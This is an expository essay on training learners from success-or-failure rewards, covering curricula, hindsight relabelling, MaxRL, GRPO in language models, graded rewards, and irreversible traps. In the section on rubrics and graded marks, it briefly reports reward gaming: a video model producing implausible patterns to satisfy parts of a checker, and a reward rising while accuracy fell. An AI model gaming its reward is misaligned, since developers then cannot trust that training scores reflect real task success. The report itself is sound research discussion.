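A value function can be learned from the success-or-failure signal alone. But if its estimates start at 0, it provides no guidance before the first success, so a random learner in the twenty-square corridor still needs about a million attempts to succeed once.

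A graded curriculum starts with easier versions of the task. Minsky thought a learning system could not solve very hard problems without one, unless it had advanced resources from the start or something like the vast search of organic evolution. In the corridor, a designer could first place the agent on the twentieth square, where a random move succeeds half the time. Once the agent has learned to step forward there, the designer moves the starting point back to the nineteenth square, and so on. Each stage takes two attempts on average to succeed, so the whole corridor takes about 40 attempts if one success is enough to learn each step.

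Every attempt still scores 0 or 1, but the designer supplies a good deal of knowledge by choosing the starting squares. To place the agent next to the goal, the designer must already know where the goal is and roughly how to approach it. A curriculum therefore weakens the claim that the designer needs to provide only a success-or-failure signal. Self-play weakens it less, because the opponent gets harder without anyone arranging the order.

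### Learning from a failure as if it were a success

A hockey player who shoots and misses to the right has still learned how to hit that spot, and the shot would have gone in if the net had stood further to the right. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) turned this idea into an algorithm. The agent's policy takes a goal as an extra input. After each attempt, the algorithm stores what happened with the original goal, then stores it again as if the agent had been aiming for something it did reach.

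"Hindsight Experience Replay" first tests relabelled goals on a puzzle with a row of n bits. Each action flips one bit, and the agent has to turn a random starting row into a random target row. It gets −1 for every step on which the rows differ. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible rows, so an agent that acts at random practically never reaches the target, and rewarding it for visiting unfamiliar rows doesn't help because there are too many of them. A deep Q-network solved the puzzle for up to 13 bits without relabelled goals and up to 50 with them. Relabelling treats the row that a sequence of flips ends on as its target, so every sequence becomes an example of how to reach a target. From many such examples, the network can learn to flip the bits that differ.

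Andrychowicz and colleagues then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck to a target beyond the arm's reach, and lift a box to a point in the air. The score only recorded whether the object was close enough to its target. Relabelling worked better with this score than with graded rewards based on distance, and the policies also worked on a physical robot. For the lifting task, they started half of the training attempts with the box already in the gripper. They later found they could instead put the target on the table in some attempts, which also makes the task easier.

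The method needs a family of goals and a way to tell which goal a given situation satisfies. This is simple when the goal is a position, or in Countdown, the number puzzle used to train language models, where a calculation that misses its target and comes to 947 is a correct answer to the same puzzle with 947 as its target. It is harder with proofs, because a proof with a false step usually doesn't prove anything else.

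The choice of new goal also matters. In the simplest version, the agent treats the place where it ended up as its goal. After a fall in the cliff corridor, that would teach it how to reach the bottom of the cliff. Relabelling with squares it passed on the way is more useful, because an agent that fell from the third square had first walked there successfully.

Hindsight relabelling supports the claim that the designer doesn't need a graded score, as long as the check for success can apply to many goals. But it isn't evidence that one bit per attempt is enough, because nearly all of the extra information comes from recording where the agent went.

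### Giving rare successes more weight

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) changes what the learner tries to maximise, but keeps the score and the observations the same. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average success rate over a set of problems. The paper's method, MaxRL, aims to maximise the average logarithm of the success rate. With the logarithm, raising the success rate on one problem from 1% to 2% counts as much as raising it on another from 50% to 100%.

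The slope of log p is the slope of p, divided by p, so a problem with a 1% success rate gets a hundred times its usual weight. The value of p is unknown, but the learner can make N attempts at each problem and count the successes, K. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the updates from the successful attempts and divides by N, whereas MaxRL divides by K and makes no update if K is 0.

With a limited number of attempts, the method only approximates the logarithm. Tajwar and colleagues start from the series

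log p = −(1 − p) − (1 − p)²/2 − (1 − p)³/3 − …

and prove that N attempts give, on average, the slope of the first N terms. The first term alone is ordinary reinforcement learning. The slopes of the terms form a geometric series, which adds up to [1 − (1 − p)ᴺ]/p times the slope of p. In the earlier example with one decision and two actions, the slope of p is p(1 − p), so the average update becomes

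[1 − (1 − p)ᴺ] × (1 − p)

The part in brackets is the chance that at least one of the N attempts succeeds. The rest, 1 − p, is the update a supervised learner gets from the correct label. So MaxRL learns as fast as a supervised learner when its group of attempts contains a success, and learns nothing when every attempt fails.

| Method | Average update at p = 0.01 | Average update at p = 0.000001 |
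|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 0.0099 | 0.000001 |
| GRPO with large groups | 0.099 | 0.001 |
| MaxRL, 16 attempts | 0.147 | 0.000016 |
| MaxRL, 1,024 attempts | 0.99 | 0.001 |
| Supervised learning | 0.99 | 1.0 |

GRPO falls in between because it divides by the standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)). Its large-group figure for a success rate of one in a million assumes groups big enough to contain some successes.

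For a single problem, dividing by K amounts to taking larger steps, which a designer could do by raising the step size directly. Dividing by K helps when training on many problems at once, because no single step size suits both the easy and the hard ones.

Tajwar and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. They hid the labels from the learner and told it only whether each guess was right. Ordinary reinforcement learning barely improved, even with 1,024 guesses per photograph, while MaxRL came close to supervised training once it had enough guesses. If each guess has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right, 1,024 guesses will include at least one correct guess 64% of the time, so the ordinary method was getting successes but using them poorly. This is good evidence against judging a method by how many bits it receives, since both methods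 received the same kind of score from the same number of guesses.

In a second experiment, a small network learned to find its way through a million different mazes. It first had some supervised training, because otherwise it might never have reached an exit. MaxRL with 4 attempts per maze did better than a standard policy gradient with 128. On mathematics problems, language models trained with MaxRL needed between 2.3 and 19.2 times fewer sampled answers than models trained with GRPO to have the same chance of including a correct one, assuming a perfect checker.

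The method handles only two-valued scores, and its inventors made these comparisons themselves. Other researchers have begun to build on it. *RL2ML* (2026) studies a range of objectives between ordinary reinforcement learning and maximum likelihood, and *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the same weighting of rare successes.

Of these remedies, MaxRL is the strongest support for the claim that a success-or-failure signal is enough, because the designer adds only repeated attempts. However, its reweighting makes better use of rare successes but cannot help a learner that never succeeds.

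### Streams without feedback

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), who are among the strongest supporters of learning from reward, acknowledge in *Reward is enough* that for long or infinite streams of experience, "without intermediate feedback, learning is not possible". Yet their leading example is AlphaZero, whose reward is 0 until the last move of the game.

The statement is true for an endless stream, where a score given at the end never arrives, but it is too strong for a long stream that does end. AlphaZero learned from games of a hundred moves or more, and the optimistic learner in the corridor would get through a thousand squares after at most a thousand falls. A long task is hard mainly because a beginner rarely succeeds at it and each attempt takes a long time.

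Ord's Oxford AIGI essay quotes the writer Steve Newman on training a model to manage projects that last a month. A model told only whether each project succeeded would receive at most one bit of information a month. If it succeeded once in a hundred attempts and ran its projects one after another, its first success would take more than eight years on average. A company could run a hundred copies at once if it had a hundred projects and could tolerate nearly all of them failing.

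## What success-or-failure training has done in language models

A language model can attempt a mathematics problem in minutes, and a program can mark the attempt by comparing its answer with the known one. A program can also mark computer code by running a set of tests on it. Developers can therefore collect huge numbers of marked attempts, and they now routinely train language models on them. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

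### Groups of answers

The usual algorithm is again GRPO or a close relative. It compares the score of each of the model's N answers to a problem with the group's average and makes the better answers more likely. If right answers score 1 and wrong ones score 0, a group with 2 right answers out of 16 has an average of 1/8, so the update weights each right answer by +7/8 and each wrong one by −1/8.

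A group whose answers are all right teaches as little as one whose answers all fail, so only mixed results help. If each answer is right with probability p, the chance of a mixed group is

1 − pᴺ − (1 − p)ᴺ

| Chance that one answer is right | Groups of 4 | Groups of 16 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 34% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 4% | 15% | 47% |
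| 0.001 | 0.4% | 1.6% | 6% |

The formula gives the same result for p and 1 − p, so the model learns from a problem it solves 99% of the time as rarely as from one it solves 1% of the time. Larger groups are more likely to be mixed, but each takes more attempts. At p = 0.1, 64 attempts produce five or six mixed groups if the developer splits them into groups of 4, and only one if they form a single group.

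### DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek made the method prominent in January 2025 with its R1 model. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) quotes a researcher who calls R1 "quite influential" among people working on AI.

DeepSeek first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by applying GRPO directly to a model that had learned to predict text, without first showing it worked solutions. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), the reward came only from rules that checked whether the answer was correct and in the required format. During training, the model started to check its own work and to switch strategies partway through a problem, although no rule rewarded either habit.

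R1-Zero scored 77.9% on a mathematics benchmark and R1 scored 79.8%, according to a press summary from Nature Asia. Both also did well on competitive programming, but the summary says that performance on some tasks, such as software engineering, had not yet improved much.

R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English, which the rules did not penalise. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company addressed this by training a model on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning and adding a reward for keeping to one language. It then trained the model on a selection of its own good answers and material on other subjects, and finished with more reinforcement learning to make it helpful and harmless. The final model therefore learned from much more than right-or-wrong marks. However, it scored only two points higher than R1-Zero on mathematics,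 so its ability in that subject seems to have come mostly from those marks.

By late 2026, the strongest models had far surpassed R1 in mathematics and coding. Their developers do not publish their full methods, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the progress came from checkable answers rather than larger models, other rewards or better examples. DeepSeek let outside scientists examine its models before publication in *Nature*, which Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* calls "a rarity for an AI company".

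### New abilities or more reliable ones

R1-Zero's results could mean that it learned to solve new kinds of problem, or that it learned to do reliably what the original model did occasionally. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), by Yang Yue and colleagues, tries to distinguish these possibilities by letting models answer each problem many times and measuring pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right.

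Suppose the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) solves one problem half the time and a harder one 2% of the time. Training raises the success rate on the easier problem to 98%, but the model stops using the approach that occasionally solved the harder one.

| | Average with 1 answer | Average with 256 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 26% | 99.7% |
| Trained model | 49% | 50% |

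Yue and colleagues tested several families of models on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. Trained models solved more problems than their base models when allowed a few attempts at each problem, but fewer when allowed many. The base models could already have produced the trained models' solutions. The researchers concluded that the base model limits what the trained model can do. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, did add new ways of reasoning.

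One weakness of pass@k is that it counts lucky guesses as successes. If a competition's answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, 256 random guesses include the right one 23% of the time. Lucky guesses matter less for code, because code is unlikely to pass good tests by luck.

Some evidence from random rewards supports Yue's conclusion. Earlier researchers had found that some of Alibaba's Qwen models got better at mathematics when trained with random rewards. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) reproduced this with 100 mathematics problems in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the ability must have been in the model already. Their explanation is that the answers a model already tends to give are sampled most often, so random rewards strengthen them most. This helps only if those answers are right.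 When they gave random rewards to another model, OLMo 3, its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 86% to about 32%.

However, the loss at large k may come more from the algorithm than from the right-or-wrong marks. The reweighting method MaxRL and evolution strategies both did better than standard training when models could answer many times. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) kept GRPO but added a bonus for unusual answers. The bonus is based on a list of numbers taken from the model's internal activity for each answer, and it is larger when few other answers in the group have a similar list. If seven of eight answers have the same list and the eighth has nothing in common with them, the seven get a bonus of about 1/7 each and the eighth gets about 1. With this bonus, the trained model no longer fell below the base model at large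 k. On one mathematics competition, it did as well with 80 answers as ordinary GRPO did with 256.

Reliability can also amount to a new ability when a task has many steps. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 300 steps correctly about once in five million attempts. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 74% of the time. In practice, the model could not do the task before this improvement, even though training only made it better at steps it usually got right. The title of *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) contradicts Yue, since it implies that training on a planned sequence of problems can extend what a base model can do.

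### How many successes a run needs

It is hard to know how likely an ordinary language model was to show a behaviour before success-or-failure training. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) controlled that likelihood by training small language models from scratch on nine million games they had generated.

In a typical game, a locked chest blocks the way out of a room, and a key and a hammer lie beside it. The key normally works four times in five. In 5% of cases the lock has changed, so only the hammer works. A failed key looks the same either way. After one failure, the chance that the lock has changed is

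0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 21%

and after two failures it is 57%. On its last try, the agent does better with the hammer once this chance passes 44%, so it should switch after two failures.

The researchers varied how often the games showed a player switching in time, from one in 23 decisions to one in 23,000. They trained each model with GRPO for 102,400 attempts, with a reward of 1 for leaving the room within a step limit. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch on none of the nine pairs of obstacle and tool, 53 on all nine, and 19 on some. When the games showed the switch in at most one in 232 decisions, none of the 90 runs learned it. Training made the switch rarer, because the key usually worked and kept earning rewards.

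Before training, the researchers calculated how many groups should contain at least one attempt that switched and won. Over 400 runs, this count predicted which runs would learn:

| Expected successful groups | Chance that the run learns to switch |
|---|---|
| about 10 | 1 in 10 |
| about 35 | 1 in 2 |
| about 80 | 9 in 10 |

The number of successful attempts was a weaker predictor. With the same total number of attempts, nine runs in ten learned the rare action when groups had 4 or 16 attempts, but only one in ten did when groups had 256. A second success in a group adds little because the group already favours the hammer. When the same 400 problems were each shown eight times instead of once, all ten runs with groups of 256 learned the action.

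At a rate of one in 232 decisions, every run failed with the original budget, but 15 of 20 runs learned the switch when given four or eight times as many attempts. The count predicted 15.1, though this is weaker evidence if those runs were also used to fit the curve. For a switch ten times rarer, the count predicts that a run would need about 40 times the original budget to have an even chance of learning it. A run may therefore fail only because its budget was too small. Restarting failed runs from the base model made things worse, because each restart discarded any progress towards the first successes.

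The study also bears on the dispute over new abilities. The marks could directly strengthen only what the model tried. In one run, the model never tried the switch for one of the nine pairs, yet the probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points, because the model had learned the general habit of changing tools from the other pairs.

The threshold of 35 is specific to this puzzle and training recipe, and a lower learning rate alone doubled or tripled it. If a threshold of 35 applied to a task that a model solves once in a million attempts, training would need about 35 million attempts, or 350 billion tokens at 10,000 tokens per attempt. The models tested had at most 85 million parameters, whereas many published language models have billions. The researchers wanted to repeat the experiment on a model with seven billion parameters, but it couldn't yet play whole games reliably.

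### Starting from zero

A larger budget doesn't help if the model has no realistic chance of ever succeeding. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, created this situation with a route-finding puzzle. Ten paths, each ten points long, lead out from a central point. The model gets a list of the connections between points and must write out the path to a given end point. A model that picked a path at random and followed it correctly would be right one time in ten. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model was never right in training, so it must also have been making mistakes in following the paths.

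They tried ordinary group training and three methods that other researchers had designed for rare success. The success rate stayed at zero with all four. Two of the methods score each step by completing the solution several times from just before it and several times from just after it, then comparing the success rates. When every completion fails, both rates are zero, so the step gets no credit. Similarly, the learned values of the random agent in the long corridor stayed at 0 until its first success.

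Prakash and Buvanesh then had stronger models complete the solutions. These models could solve 65% or 85% of the large puzzles, so at least half of the steps now got a nonzero mark. Training still failed, and the model being trained often ended up repeating characters or words. The researchers suspect that the stronger models solved the puzzles too differently from this model for the marks to be useful.

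The remedy that worked was to make half of the training puzzles easier, with five paths of five points, while keeping the algorithm and the right-or-wrong marks the same. But not every kind of easier puzzle worked. When the easier puzzles had only two paths, the model learned to check two paths and then give up. When they had very short paths, it learned to look up the answer in the list without searching. Mixing both of these kinds with the five-by-five puzzles and the original ones also worked, so a developer who doesn't know the right difficulty can include a range.

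One helper model, trained only on the five-by-five puzzles, solved about 65% of the ten-by-ten ones. Training with right-or-wrong marks on easier problems had given it a skill that the starting model never showed on the harder ones. Yue's limit therefore can't hold for every task, at least if "what the base model can do" means what it does in any realistic number of attempts. The experiment used one small model and one kind of puzzle, and Prakash and Buvanesh leave open whether the result carries over to mathematics or code.

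### Right-or-wrong marks and partial credit

Clay and colleagues argue that the supposed limit comes from sparse rewards and that partial credit removes it. Their main test uses one problem from a 2025 mathematics competition, which asks how many pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 satisfy

12x² − xy − 6y² = 0

The left side factors into (4x − 3y)(3x + 2y). Fifty-one pairs make the first factor zero and 67 make the second zero. The pair (0, 0) does both, so the answer is 51 + 67 − 1 = 117.

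Training with right-or-wrong marks raised a seven-billion-parameter model's success rate on this problem from 3.9% to 10.2%. The researchers then had another language model check for five parts of the solution and give increasing credit for each. This raised the success rate to 92.2%.

The difference is large, but it is weak evidence that training created a new ability. A model that succeeds 3.9% of the time has about a 99% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts, so by Yue's measure the base model could already do it. The researchers also trained and tested the model on this one problem, using a marking scheme they wrote for it. In another version, they first trained the model to avoid the solution, so its success rate started at 0%. Partial credit then raised its average reward to about 0.6, but the model never reached the right answer.

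Rare success doesn't fully explain why the run with right-or-wrong rewards did so badly. At a 3.9% success rate, nearly half of all groups of 16 attempts would contain both successes and failures. The length of training, or the penalty for moving too far from the original model, may also have contributed.

Here are the success rates from this study and two others that compare right-or-wrong marks with graded ones:

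| Task | Before | Right-or-wrong marks | Graded marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing a film quotation | 0.5% | 10% | nearly 50% |
| The competition problem | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| The same problem, after training to avoid the solution | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Solving mazes in video | 66.1% | 72.9% | 72.2% |
| Joining coloured dots in video | 2.4% | 2.5% | 7.9% |
| Handling objects with a real robot in altered surroundings | 41.1% | 67.8% | 72.2% |

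*Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the video results. The model presents its solution to a puzzle as a short video. On mazes, which it already solved two-thirds of the time, a pass-or-fail reward worked as well as a graded one. Only graded rewards helped on the dot puzzle, FlowFree, where the model must join pairs of coloured dots with paths that fill a grid without crossing.

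If every FlowFree puzzle were equally hard, an average success rate of 2.4% would make about a third of groups of 16 mixed. The model may have made no progress because it nearly always solved a few easy puzzles and never solved the rest, which would leave hardly any groups mixed. The formula for mixed groups applies to each problem separately, so the average success rate on a set of problems can be misleading.

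The graded mark for FlowFree was a weighted sum, with 0.35 for leaving the dots in place, 0.30 for connected colours, 0.20 for filling the grid and 0.15 for valid paths. A video in which nothing changes would earn the 0.35. GRPO reduces the harm from this because it subtracts the group's average, which cancels out credit that every answer earns. But when the researchers removed the penalty for moving away from the original model, the trained model exploited the mark by producing visually implausible patterns that satisfied parts of the checker.

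*Where Success Breaks* (Chen, Cao and Shou, 2026) studied models that control a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. The method divides each task into stages and uses a simulator to find the stage at which an attempt failed. If a task has four equally weighted stages (reaching, grasping, carrying and placing) and the arm drops the object halfway through carrying it, the attempt earns 0.625 of the credit. That becomes the mark for reaching and grasping, while carrying gets 0. The method converts each mark r into a training signal of 2r − 1, so it strengthens reaching and grasping by 0.25 and weakens carrying by 1. A single right-or-wrong mark for the whole attempt would count against all three stages.

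In simulation, with everything else the same, the model learned faster from the stage marks and ended with a higher success rate on all three tasks. The comparison on real robots is less clear. The 67.8% and 72.2% in the table are 61 and 65 successes in 90 attempts, a difference that could easily be chance, and the two methods also differed in more than their marks. Most of the improvement over the starting 41.1% came with right-or-wrong marks alone.

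Finding the stage that failed is also difficult. To find out when recovery became unlikely, Chen and colleagues reset the simulator to different moments in 192 failed attempts. Their stage marks identified the correct stage in 78% of cases, compared with 52% for always naming the most common stage. People also had to define the stages for each task by hand, so getting the better signal takes more work from the designer.

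### Confidence

A right-or-wrong mark treats a lucky guess the same as a well-founded answer. In the chest puzzle, the base models gave the hammer a probability of 22% after the key failed once and 56% after it failed twice, very close to the correct values of 21% and 57%. Reinforcement learning changed the models' probabilities to 10% and 77%. The models then made better choices and earned more rewards, but their probabilities no longer matched the real chance that the lock had changed.

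A designer can ask the model to state its confidence c along with its answer, and subtract a penalty for poor calibration. Weather forecasters have long used the squared gap between a stated probability and what happened, known as the Brier score. With this penalty, the reward becomes

mark − (c − mark)²

If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

p − p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c²

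which is greatest when c = p. A model with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if it says 60%, and 0.2 if it claims to be certain. The mark for correctness has to stay in the formula. With the penalty alone, a model could write nonsense, state a confidence of 0 and lose nothing.

The penalty weakens the training signal when success is rare. If the model states a confidence of 1%, a right answer earns 0.0199 and a wrong one loses 0.0001, a difference of only 0.02. With the plain right-or-wrong mark, the difference is 1. Standard GRPO restores some of this difference by dividing by the group's standard deviation. Without that step, a model that reports its confidence honestly gets the weakest signal on the problems it most needs to learn.

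### Rubrics, step marks and written feedback

Some tasks, such as writing a history essay, have no answer key. For general requests, DeepSeek scored R1's answers with a neural network that estimates what people would prefer, but only in the last stage of training, when the model could already reason well. A rubric is a more explicit way to score answers. Someone lists what a good essay should contain, such as correct dates, a reply to an opposing view and an explanation of how the causes are connected, and a language model awards points for each. A rubric gives partial credit and shows which criteria the essay failed, but it also rewards an essay that mentions every item without making an argument.

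Any judge that estimates quality will pass some bad work, and this matters most when good work is rare. Suppose one answer in 100 is right, and the judge passes every right answer and 2% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it passes one right answer and about two wrong ones, so about two-thirds of the answers it passes are wrong. If half of the answers were right, only about 2% of the answers it passes would be wrong.

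Marking each step gives the judge more chances to be wrong. With a 2% error rate per step, about a third of 20-step solutions receive at least one wrong mark. Partial credit can also train a model toward something other than the intended goal. In the film-quotation test, Clay and colleagues scored each attempt by how many letters would have to change to match the quotation. This helped the model that rarely produced the quotation, but a model that already produced it often did worse than with a strict right-or-wrong mark, probably because a near miss earned almost as much as an exact match. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), an engineer who trained models on one or a few processors describes a reward that rose for 1,302 training steps while accuracy fell.

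Written feedback can contain much more information than a number. The comment "you counted (0, 0) twice" shows where a solution to the competition problem went wrong and how to correct it. But a policy gradient can't use a sentence directly. One option is to let the model revise its answer using the comment, check the revision, and then train the model to give the revised answer without seeing the comment. This last step is supervised learning, so it can teach the model methods it would not have found by itself, as distillation did in Yue's study. It can also teach the model the commenter's mistakes if nobody can check the revision.

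A stronger model can instead correct the student's own attempts token by token. Verma cites a Qwen team report that this method reached a leading mathematics score with about a tenth of the computing that reinforcement learning needed. But the method requires a teacher that is already better at the task, and the developers of the strongest model may not have one.

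## Why some dangers cannot be learned by trying

A language model that gets a mathematics problem wrong can retry it thousands of times, but an agent that steps off a real cliff can't try again. Suppose the corridor of four squares runs beside such a cliff, and nobody can put the agent back on the first square after a fall. With restarts, an agent that chooses at random would fall 15 times, on average, before it first reached the end. Without them, it gets only one attempt, and its chance of ever crossing is 1/16.

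The fall still produces a score of 0, which marks the step as a mistake, but the agent can no longer use that information. A better learning algorithm doesn't help. The optimistic agent never steps off from the same square twice, but it has nothing to guide its first choice on each square, so its chance of crossing is also 1/16. Raising the penalty for a fall doesn't help either, because an agent that has never fallen has never received the penalty.

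A trap is a situation the agent cannot leave and where high reward is no longer possible. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, defines traps in terms of regret, which is the expected reward of the best policy minus that of the agent. An ordinary mistake adds a limited amount of regret, but in a trap regret keeps growing in proportion to time, whatever the agent does next.

### Heaven or Hell

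In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) reduce the difficulty to a single choice they call the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which.

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 per step in Heaven and 0 in Hell. In one version of the world, action 1 leads to Heaven and action 2 leads to Hell. In a second version, the actions are swapped. An algorithm picks action 1 first with the same probability p in both versions, because the agent has seen nothing that could distinguish them.

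| Version | Chance of reaching Heaven | Expected regret over T steps |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 leads to Heaven | p | (1 − p)T |
| Action 2 leads to Heaven | 1 − p | pT |

The two regrets add up to T, so at least one of them is T/2 or more. Tossing a coin gives T/2 in both versions, and no algorithm can guarantee less. More computing power doesn't help, because the agent has no evidence about which version it faces until it has chosen.

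In Kosoy's version, the good action gives a reward of 1 and leaves the agent where it is, while the bad one leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. An agent that guesses right the first time can repeat the same action and stay safe. But it still doesn't know whether the other action would give more reward. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) makes the same point about untried actions in general. Any of them could lead to "paradise or disaster", and an agent that learns only by trying actions can't predict which.

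Kosoy concludes that nobody can solve this problem without prior knowledge of the environment. The agent must know enough about a trap before reaching it. Kosoy points out that for tasks people can already do, this knowledge exists, and the difficulty is getting it into the algorithm.

### What the usual guarantees assume

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms come with a proof that their average regret per step shrinks towards zero. These proofs are consistent with the Heaven or Hell problem because each either relies on an assumption that rules the problem out or uses a definition of regret that leaves it out.

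One common assumption is that the world resets, as in a 2017 result by Azar and others that Plaut and colleagues cite. If every episode starts again on the first square, an agent that falls loses at most the rest of that episode. The proof then limits how fast the losses grow, but they need not stop. Suppose the number of falls grows as the square root of the number of episodes, with 10 falls in the first hundred episodes and 1,000 in the first million. The share of episodes that end in a fall drops from 10% to 0.1%. That is excellent in a simulator, but Kosoy considers it unacceptable for a spaceship, surgery or a rescue, if a simulator can't capture enough of the real task to train the agent reliably.

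A reset also restores only the training environment, so it can't undo any effects that training trials have had on the outside world.

Auer, Jaksch and Ortner, in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, do without resets but assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. For each pair of states, they take the average number of steps that the quickest policy needs, and the largest of these averages is the diameter, D. With S states and A actions, the regret of their algorithm UCRL2 after T steps is very probably no more than about

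D × S × √(A × T)

ignoring a constant and a logarithm. Divided by T, this shrinks as T grows. But beside the real cliff, no policy leads from the bottom back to the first square, so D is infinite and the formula gives no limit on regret. Auer and colleagues write that a finite diameter "seems necessary" for interesting bounds, since exploration can take an agent into a bad part of the environment and it may need about D steps to get back.

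UCRL2 also explores by optimism. Among all the models that fit its observations, it acts on the one with the highest achievable reward. This is an efficient way to learn what an unfamiliar action does when the agent can return afterwards, but it can also lead the agent to try actions it cannot undo, such as stepping off a cliff.

Researchers have partly relaxed this assumption. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) allows for states that the agent can never reach. Without prior knowledge, the agent can't distinguish these from states that are very hard to reach, and the paper proves that no efficient algorithm can keep regret as low as it could with a finite diameter. That result concerns states the agent can't reach, not states it can't leave, such as the bottom of the cliff. Recent theory often keeps the original assumption. For example,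 *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) assumes a communicating environment, which means one with a finite diameter.

Another approach is to compare the agent's performance with the best it could still achieve from its current position. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if this gap eventually closes in every environment of a given class, and weakly so if it closes on average. An agent that has entered Hell meets this standard immediately, because every action available there is equally bad. The standard therefore doesn't penalize the agent for entering Hell. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this problem, which they think is unavoidable for learning algorithms in environments with traps.

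All simplified theories make false assumptions, and many are still useful. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) explains why assuming that every mistake is reversible is more dangerous than most such assumptions. An algorithm that assumes noise follows a bell curve often does only slightly worse when it doesn't, but one that assumes every mistake is reversible can fail completely because it ignores the mistakes that aren't.

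### The arithmetic of survival

Traps also break the usual link between average and total performance. Plaut and colleagues (2024) point out that an agent has to survive every step, so its overall chance of survival is the product of its chances at each step. If each step of random exploration has a probability q of being fatal, the chance of surviving n steps is (1 − q)ⁿ.

| Risk per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
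|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent with a 0.1% risk of a fatal mistake at each step would survive for 1,000 steps on average, which is only five full-length attempts by the robot arm that drops pens into a bowl. MuZero practised each Atari game for 20 billion frames. An agent would need a risk per frame of about one in two trillion to have a 99% chance of surviving that much practice.

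The agent could explore less as it learns, but the risk would have to fall quickly. Suppose the chance of a fatal action is 1/2 on the first step, 1/3 on the second, 1/4 on the third and so on. The chance of surviving n steps is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1)

which approaches zero. If the risks are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance of survival never falls below 1/2. The difference is that these smaller risks add up to a finite total, while 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit. If every exploratory action carries at least some fixed risk, keeping the total finite means that the agent must sooner or later stop exploring.

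### Agents that are optimal in the end

An agent that stops exploring may miss something better, so it must keep exploring if it is to become optimal in every environment. Cohen and colleagues prove that if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, and there are no resets, then with probability 1 it will be either destroyed or incapacitated.

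To illustrate the proof, suppose an agent repeatedly passes a ledge, and each jump off it has a 1% chance of destroying the agent. The agent jumps ten times, survives, and never jumps again. Now imagine a second world that is identical up to the eleventh jump, after which every reward is maximal forever. An agent that never makes the eleventh jump observes the same things in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. In the second world, it passes up maximal reward every time it passes the ledge, so it isn't eventually optimal there. To be eventually optimal in every world, it must make the eleventh jump and, by the same argument, every later one. Its chance of surviving n jumps is 0.99ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows.

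The agent avoids destroying itself only if opportunities to do so stop coming up. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated. A chess program would lose nothing this way, but a person or an autopilot that could no longer do anything fatal would have lost most ordinary abilities. Cohen and colleagues mention that even a pen gives someone the means of self-destruction.

The theorem needs the No Heaven Assumption, that the agent's real environment doesn't offer nearly maximal reward forever. Without it, an agent might already be doing so well that no world it imagined could offer much more reward. Cohen and colleagues also prove a slightly weaker result for agents that are optimal only on average, whose chances to destroy themselves may continue but must become rare.

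Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy can be strongly optimal in all computable environments. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) then constructed an agent that meets this standard by exploring at random times, so the theorem about strongly optimal agents applies to at least one known agent.

However, the result sets no time limit on the agent's destruction, which could come long after any real machine has worn out. It also applies only to agents that treat every computable world as possible, including one in which the eleventh jump leads to paradise. One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, though it bothered him that he might be missing out. Most people would call that good judgement, but an agent that never tries such things can't be eventually optimal in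 every possible world.

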